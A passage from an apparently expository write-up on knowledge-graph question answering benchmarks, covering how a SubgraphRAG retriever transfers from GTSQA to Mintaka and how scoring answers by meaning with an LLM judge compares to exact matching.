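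Retrievers trained on GTSQA transferred well to Mintaka, a human-curated Wikidata benchmark. With SubgraphRAG finding the facts and GPT-5-mini writing the answers, the system got 85.8% right after training on GTSQA and 86.1% after training on Mintaka itself, a target drop of 0.3 points. GPT-5-mini alone got 79.1%, so most of the score does not depend on retrieval. But SubgraphRAG added 6.7 points when trained on GTSQA, nearly as much as the 7.0 it added when trained on Mintaka. The design may have helped, because only the retriever was trained on a benchmark, so the model that wrote the answers had no opportunity to learn either benchmark's patterns.

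### Scoring answers by meaning

Exact matching can reject a correct answer because of its wording. For the WebQSP question "What is the Australian dollar called?", the answer key has "AUD", so "Australian dollar" counts as wrong. This can widen a target drop, since only a model fine-tuned on the benchmark can learn which form of a name the key uses.

To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge inexact matches by meaning on KGQAGen-10k. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 9 points when it answered alone, but by only 2 when it had the relevant facts, probably because it could copy the names from them. Cattaneo and colleagues made a similar comparison on GTSQA, using GPT-5-mini as the judge. Scores rose by 3 to 5 points for language models alone and by 1 to 3 points for systems with retrieval, and the ranking stayed the same.

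These gains suggest that wording could account for a few points of a drop when one system has learned the key's format and the other has not. But scoring by meaning does not correct false answers in the key. The judge still compares each answer with the key, so a model that names Peru's current president is marked wrong as long as the key lists Humala.
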